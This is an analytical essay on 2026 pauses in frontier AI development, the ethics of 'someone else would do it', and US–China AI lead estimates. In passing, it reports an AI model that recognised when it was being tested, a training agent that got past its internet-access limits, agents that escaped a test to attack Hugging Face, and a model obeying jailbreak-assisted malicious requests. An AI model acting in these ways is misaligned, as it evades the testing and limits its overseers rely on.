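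The August pause gave OpenAI time to tighten its security and run more tests on Astra, but Rodriguez reports that about half the time the model could tell it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't judge whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. This time the company paused most training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September it halted GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

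OpenAI's rivals did not wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to Anthropic, Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding ability. But companies prepare such releases long in advance, so Google would probably have released these models whether or not OpenAI paused.

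OpenAI does not seem to have fallen far behind. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the AI blogger Zvi describes in *AI #195* as level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and three points behind on another. No known published figures show OpenAI losing customers, investors or researchers because of its pauses, though Rodriguez plausibly argues that every week of delay lets rivals win them over.

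Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that by holding back the Mythos models, the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large. Anthropic still raised about $81 billion that November in the largest stock market flotation on record.

Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts after Anthropic turned down demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily's summary. This is the clearest sign that customers noticed a refusal, and it favoured the company that refused. But that dispute was about what a customer could demand, and users lost nothing by it. People who admire a company for standing up to the military may be less patient when it makes them wait for a better model.

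### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws to enforce the slower pace he had called for in a September essay, and listed steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for those laws. Anthropic had moved its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. It would also delay general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

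Amodei said that no accident had prompted the six-week delay, and that it would last longer if the safety work was not ready by January. He called the delay very substantial in an industry where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2025. On that estimate, a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. But Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits to train the next one.

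Some critics accused Anthropic of presenting a missed schedule as a moral choice. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it gave investors before selling shares, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and described it as a way to protect the model from theft. Companies can be punished for misleading investors, so the prospectus is better evidence of the motive than the essay, though it can't show that training would otherwise have begun on time. Anthropic paused releases only after releasing Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so it gave up less by pausing than it would have a month earlier.

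The fall in Anthropic's market value doesn't show how much holding back cost the company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei's reference to "costly delays" and reports that the company's value had fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion. But investors had known about the training delay before they bought, and AI shares in general were falling.

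Amodei fears full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without human involvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. This step is the closest to the danger he describes, but also the shortest. He wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate Anthropic from a system it cannot stop. Waiting 14 days each time would then gain 84 days. He objects most that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its rivals must do the same. Amodei could answer that 90 days might use up most of his company's lead, leaving a less careful company in front.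 That reply holds only if Anthropic is much more careful than whoever replaces it.

Amodei rests his case on what he calls the Race to the Top rather than on getting there first. In this race, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he claims those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field.

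There is one good recent example of an AI company following another's lead. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Amodei committed Anthropic in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and that Altman then said OpenAI would do the same. Zvi thinks neither company has fully kept the promise, because both want to protect their trade secrets. Letting in evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind. Steps that slow a company down, like the six-week delay, would show whether it can slow its competitors by example, but no rival was known to have matched that delay by early December.

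### Does "someone else would do it" excuse anyone?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives," but accepted that his departure alone would not slow the race.

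His statement, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives at length in Turkish, is an insider's account of the replacement argument. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they think they must build the technology themselves. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down and tell themselves it was happening anyway.

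The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do it anyway in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He found it very hard for anyone who judges actions wholly or mainly by their consequences to refute. He distinguished it from a similar excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

To answer the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter, Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Next time, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit does a hundredth of the harm. He called this the principle of divisibility. So a researcher can't excuse work on a dangerous model by saying that thousands of others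 contributed too.

The principle does not answer a bandit who says that if he had stayed at home, another man would have taken his beans. Glover thought the answer then had to rest on side effects, which people tend to underestimate. Someone who refuses may make it easier for others to refuse and make them less deferential to powerful people. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of class notes on Glover's paper, describes an awkward consequence of judging the excuse by its effects. If people would misuse the excuse whenever it suited them, it might be best to keep it secret even where it is valid.

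Coxon's resignation shows why side effects matter. Anthropic could presumably replace him with another pretraining researcher, but his post drew more than 115 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which made his sincerity harder to question, though he still held OpenAI shares. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. It is too early to tell whether the attention changed what any company did.

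A company known for its caution that builds AI also lets others cite it as proof that building AI is acceptable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira as saying that if Anthropic builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI."

Other philosophers deny that whether an act is wrong depends only on the difference one person makes. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) includes the objection that acting unfairly is wrong even if nobody else bears a heavier burden as a result. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Because they murdered him together even though neither made a difference individually, Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of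 acts that together cause harm.

On Parfit's view, if two companies both build a disastrous system, neither is excused by what the other did, since the disaster would not have happened if both had stopped. But his principle doesn't settle what a company should do when it cannot stop the other and might make the outcome less bad by staying. Bernard Williams imagined such a case two years before Glover's paper. George, a chemist, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons or leave it to a keener rival. Williams thought that telling George to take the job simply because of the results ignored his integrity. Glover suspected that someone who refuses even when this makes things worse may care too much about his own moral purity.

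That disagreement returned in November 2026, when Scott Alexander criticised what he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness." Its supporters think companies worried about AI should stop and their employees should quit, whether or not others continue. Alexander wants a global pause but doubts governments will agree to one. If they don't, he would rather have careful people inside the leading companies.

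Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that stopping unilaterally would do harm if every careful person left and there were no global pause. He thinks a few resignations may help even then, by raising the alarm. He rejects the idea that a wrong is acceptable because someone else would commit it. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says that safety-minded companies racing for a lead would come to distrust each other, and each would see the others as careless rivals it had to beat.

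Alexander's argument is stronger for Hubinger than for Coxon. A company that loses a safety researcher may replace them with someone less able or less worried, but losing a pretraining researcher mainly slows it down somewhat. Alexander might reply that a careful company needs speed to stay ahead. But Coxon told Axios that the industry was sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that people could use this fear to justify pressing on. He also said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He objected to building the technology under such pressure at all, and a more careful employer would not have removed that pressure.

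## Whether China would take the lead if the United States slowed AI

The fear of China that Jacob Coxon described rests largely on the checkable claim that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would carry on at the same speed and overtake them. This is the replacement argument applied to China. China has companies able and willing to build frontier AI, so the argument's first premise holds. It is much less clear how soon they would catch up, because part of their speed comes from following American companies.

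### What each side said in autumn 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, provided companies used the time for safety research.

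Amodei's plan had three steps. Frontier developers would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei had written earlier that slowing AI substantially was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. In September he proposed a limited slowdown. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, China could pull ahead and dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

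Amodei therefore wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible," as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, lists his methods: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, better protecting models from theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation.

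Amodei also proposed four levels of agreement with China, according to Aditya Sinha's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. One of the middle levels is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The highest is a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely.

President Trump rejected the idea within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI, wins. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. He also wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they make, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its advantage over China and that AI companies could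 regulate themselves.

China's foreign ministry did not offer to slow down either. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, thought American companies only wanted others to slow down while they kept going. Andrei Sakharov had similarly expected Soviet leaders to see an American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb as a trick.

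Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month. They agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, which the American side called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese side a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to Axios and The Express Tribune. Neither the hotline nor the talks limit how fast anyone develops AI. In his November essay, Amodei applauded the hotline and repeated that the United States should seek agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

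### How far behind China is

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. Its starting estimate combines the work of two research groups:

1. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, counting from public release.
2. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. From the way capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that this should be worth a lead of about 13 months.
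3. IFP estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months for China. It bases this partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek with distilling its R1 model.
4. That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch measured.

ChinaTalk concludes that without help from American work, Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind. Besides distilling American models, Chinese companies can wait until American companies have shown which methods work, buy the same training data for much less a few months later, read published research, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls all this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

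The two estimates agree somewhat less closely than they appear to. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It also estimates that copying by every route gains China more than 6.5 months. With both adjustments, China would be more than 15 months behind without copying, which is more than the American advantage in computing power explains. The American companies may have other advantages, such as talent, or one of the estimates may be wrong by a few months. ChinaTalk also acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce.

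Estimates of the computing advantage differ too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), by a law professor at Peking University, cites a ratio of about ten to one for AI infrastructure as a whole. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's case for staying ahead of China, cites a forecast of eleven to one if Washington tightens its controls. On IFP's figures, a ratio of 16, or four doublings, corresponds to 13 months, which is about 3.25 months per doubling. At that rate, a ratio of ten would correspond to about 11 months. Large differences in computing power translate into small differences in time, so using ten instead of 16 changes the result by only about two months.

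Other measures make the gap look smaller. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by only 2.7%, though a small difference in scores can still take months to close. By contrast, Alberto suggested in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the West's position.

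### How slowing the leader can slow the follower

If democracies can slow only by the size of their lead, a seven-month lead allows a seven-month slowdown. Amodei wanted a year or two, which explains why he asked for tighter export controls along with the slowdown, since the lead would have to grow first. Four months earlier, Anthropic had written that closing the loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

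An American slowdown would delay the most dangerous models for longer if it also slowed Chinese companies by leaving them less to copy. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and halve their pace. If Chinese companies keep to their old pace, they catch up after 14 months, and the slowdown has delayed the most dangerous models by seven months. If having less to copy slows the Chinese companies by a quarter, they catch up after 28 months, and the delay is 14 months. The quarter is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one, but even a modest dependence on American work would double the delay.

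ChinaTalk looked at two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government limits what companies put into AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. In the other, companies develop models as fast as before but test them longer before release.

Limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead. The next table shows the eventual lead, in months, after two possible cuts in US computing power. It applies the rate of 3.25 months per doubling and assumes that China's computing power stays the same.

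| Cut in American computing power | Ratio to China | Lead with no copying | Lead if copying is still worth 6.5 months | Lead if copying still wins back half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Three-quarters | 4 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |

The last column is probably more realistic than the one before it. Distillation brings a weaker model closer to a stronger one, so it helps less when the two are already close, and it cannot easily take the weaker model past the stronger one. But cutting American computing power by three-quarters would still leave the United States with very little lead. If China doubled its own computing power in the meantime, it would gain as much as if the Americans had halved theirs again. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

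Delaying releases has a different effect, because American engineers would still have the new models. If American companies held each model for six months longer, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. If Chinese progress depended entirely on those models, China would fall six months further behind what American companies had in-house, and the gap between products on sale would stay the same. If it didn't depend on them at all, China would fall no further behind in-house, and the gap between products would shrink from seven months to one. ChinaTalk estimates that China is somewhere between these two cases, so it expects delays to preserve the American in-house lead and perhaps widen it.

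But longer release delays would do little about the danger that alarmed Amodei. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, and delaying a model's release does not protect anyone while its developer is still testing it. ChinaTalk accepts that release delays are not really pacing, since capabilities grow as fast as before. Delaying releases is therefore safer for the American lead than slowing development, but it gains less time for research on controlling AI.

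### How the estimate could be wrong

ChinaTalk's estimate of copying is the part of its argument most likely to go out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data that distillers get by 90 to 99%. At OpenAI, hired attackers used to recover hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now do so less than 1% of the time. If these defences hold, Chinese companies should drop back towards the 13-month gap, and the United States could slow down for longer without losing its lead. But a US slowdown would no longer do much to slow Chinese companies, because they would be relying on their own work.

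The defences may not hold. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, a company can't hide everything, because the customer has to receive the code and can see each action the model takes. Chinese companies can test the code by running it and train on what works.

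Chinese companies have copied American models most heavily in programming. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had used about 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of these, mostly related to AI agents that write code. In September Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, which targeted software engineering and long tasks. Most AI research is software work, so China may be closest to the United States in the ability that matters most for automating AI research.

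China could also get more computing power. Anthropic estimates that the chips Huawei makes will provide 4% as much processing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need or buy the most advanced machines for printing chips. But its companies also use American chips. Federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in South-East Asian data centres, which American export controls do not cover. Anthropic wants the US government to close these routes and would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, so its forecasts should be treated with caution. There is less reason to doubt its point that Chinese executives themselves name computing power as their main constraint.

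Abiri thinks the controls may be strengthening China. Chinese companies responded by stockpiling chips and finding ways to do more with less. DeepSeek trained a model comparable to one of OpenAI's for about $6 million, while American competitors spent roughly $100 million, though Abiri adds that DeepSeek's total development cost was probably much higher. He also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. More spending and patents don't necessarily mean more chips, however, and Huawei's small share suggests that the effort has not yet succeeded.

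Better methods are also unlikely to make up for a shortage of chips for long. Anson Ho of Epoch sees little reason to expect companies with less computing power to find such methods sooner, since they can run fewer experiments. ChinaTalk adds that the best Chinese ideas spread to American companies too. These arguments are convincing as long as American companies keep running their experiments. A strict limit on research would reduce the number they run and shrink the advantage Ho describes.

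Self-improving AI could upset these estimates more than anything else, because they come from years in which people did most of the research. Suppose American companies agreed not to let AI automate their research and so worked at half their old pace, while Chinese companies let it double theirs. A seven-month American lead would disappear in less than five months. Automated research also needs computing power, so Chinese companies might not manage to double their pace. Still, a ban on automating research could endanger the American lead far more than a cap on chips, although automated research is what Amodei most wants to restrain.

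A follower might also speed up because the leader has slowed. In the Leuven model described earlier, this is called Subversion. Sinha sees Amodei's essay as a plan for coping with it, which assumes that China won't stop and uses export controls to keep it from overtaking the United States. He complains that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. But Chinese companies that already use every chip they can get have little room to speed up. They could skip safety tests, but they reportedly do few now. According to Anthropic, only three of China's 13 leading AI companies had published any safety evaluations by 2025.

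That last figure bears on another premise of the replacement argument, that the rival would do at least as much harm. In a test by an American government centre, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often let anyone download their models and remove their safeguards. However, the publicly known serious accidents of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence that Chinese developers are worse at preventing misuse is fairly good, but it does not show that they are more likely to lose control of a model.

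In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), Elliot Leavy objects that counting months of lead measures only half of the contest, because a country can also win by owning the free, downloadable models that everyone else builds on. Users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months. Amodei wants someone to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it, so Leavy expects Amodei's plan to eliminate American rivals to Qwen. He may be right about that, but Qwen became popular while American companies were working at full speed, so its success is not evidence about what a slowdown would do.

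### What a lead is worth

Policymakers who oppose safety rules often assume that a country can win first and deal with the dangers later. Abiri calls this the Regulation Sacrifice and argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies enough to matter, and getting there first adds more to a country's security than it takes away.

He thinks all three are false, and his best evidence is against the first. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though American companies attracted about twelve times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2024. Researchers change jobs, developers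 publish their models, and computing costs keep falling.

Part of that convergence may be an illusion, because two models that get nearly everything right on a test will score almost the same however different they are. If Stanford's figure of 2.7% for 2026 measures the same thing as the earlier 1.7%, the gap has also stopped closing. Epoch's seven-month figure suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. The United States can stay ahead for years, as it has so far, even if each new ability remains exclusively American for only about seven months.

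Abiri's conclusion holds for the advantage gained from a single model. If American companies race to build something that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, Chinese companies will probably have it within a year, partly by copying, so the race brings the danger forward for everyone. The argument is weaker if seven months is long enough to do something irreversible, such as disabling a rival's defences, and Abiri accepts that racing might then be rational.

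Abiri's case against the second assumption relies more on analogy. He points to companies that say good governance streamlined their work, and to research on environmental rules, which did not ruin the car industry. The same may well be true of disclosure requirements and safety tests, but it can't be true of a rule whose purpose is to slow companies down. His article therefore supports regulating AI but doesn't show what would be lost in a deliberate slowdown.

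Bauschard questions what a lead in AI would mean. China might have more AI in its factories, cars and hospitals while the United States has the model that solves the hardest mathematical problems. A model alone also cannot build a drone, which takes minerals, factories, energy and trained people. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that it would obey the Chinese government. If nobody can control the most capable systems, a Chinese lead is dangerous to China as well, which gives Beijing its own reason to slow down.

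A very large American lead could bring a different danger. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or attack the American effort before it was too late. Amodei worries more about a small lead, and told ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports him, because the smaller the lead, the less careful the leader can be. But the model leaves out the possibility that the laggard attacks the leader, as China could.

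### Is China in the same race?

Abiri lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* among several works that dispute the story of an AI arms race. He cites it again in arguing that the story survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple message. Such a story can start a real race. American leaders built up their weapons in response to an imagined missile gap, and this led to a real arms race within a few years.

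China's government wants to lead in AI. Anthropic points to tens of billions of dollars of state money for AI and chips, and to Chinese military plans to use AI to overtake the United States. It is less clear what Beijing wants to be first at. Its AI+ programme aims to bring AI into the economy and government, with an emphasis on robots and other physical machines. A government racing to build superintelligence might do this, but so might one that did not expect superintelligence soon. Even Anthropic warns against the word "race" because it suggests a finish line.

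Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, finds it odd that a state so ready to suppress anything harmful has not tried to slow AI research. Chinese leaders may not believe in the danger, or they may believe in it but fear falling further behind, which is the same reasoning Johnson and Bessent use. Persuading them to slow down would require evidence of the danger in the first case and a promise they could check in the second. Either explanation fits China's position paper on AI governance, which Abiri describes as warning against any framework that would contain the country's progress.

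Hostile American language about China probably makes an agreement harder to reach. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci says it is unrealistic to call China a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate. He cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, though he notes that it did not cover political leaders. The terms of the offer are a bigger obstacle than the language. Amodei's plan asks China to accept limits while the United States works to widen its lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to use the threat of throttling as leverage for a mutual deal.

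### What inspectors would have to measure

A joint slowdown would require each government to know whether the other was complying. Sinha compares the problem with two Cold War agreements. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which nobody could detect from a distance. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), Amodei's model for a speed limit, capped missiles, which governments could count by satellite, but they cannot use satellites to measure how fast an AI system is improving its successor.

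Inspectors would need to know several different things, and some are much easier to find out than others:

- **How many advanced chips each country has, and where.** Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, so this is the easiest part. But the inspectors would also have to trace smuggled chips and those that companies rent abroad.
- **What the chips are doing.** The same hardware can train a new model or serve customers, so a count alone does not reveal which.
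- **How much of the research AI is doing.** A speed limit on self-improvement depends on this, and the evidence is inside the companies, in records of who wrote the code and chose the experiments.
- **How capable the unreleased models are.** The best American models may be months ahead of anything on sale, so public tests would miss a violation.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about AI models, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, though he prefers pacing to a pause. Amodei concedes that companies may find ways around limits on inputs. The evaluators he proposes would observe training and research from inside the company, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. That may work within one country, but a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic, or an American one at DeepSeek, would see the methods that the company most wants to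 keep from a rival. Argentina and Brazil let in each other's nuclear inspectors, but they seem never to have been racing, and neither had a lead to protect.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to speed up work on technology that would let countries that distrust each other check compliance with an agreement. They write for the Institute for Progress, which produced the estimate of what distillation is worth to China, and they are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They suggest setting thresholds in advance for when automated research becomes dangerous, rather than slowing AI across the board. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move people and chips from the riskiest research to making automation safer. Inspectors would have to recognise a particular kind of research, which is harder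 than counting chips but easier than measuring the speed of a whole industry.

Inspections could work even if they missed some hidden chips. On IFP's figures, a secret project with a sixteenth of the other side's computing power would be about 13 months behind if it could not copy, so even a slow inspection could catch it in time. A project that started with a stolen copy of the latest model would be much closer, so verification would also depend on the companies' security. The limit would also have to become stricter every year. By Abiri's figures, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, fell from $4.6 million to $450,000 in two years. If costs kept falling at that rate, a hidden data centre too small to matter when the agreement was signed could do the work of one ten times its size two years later.
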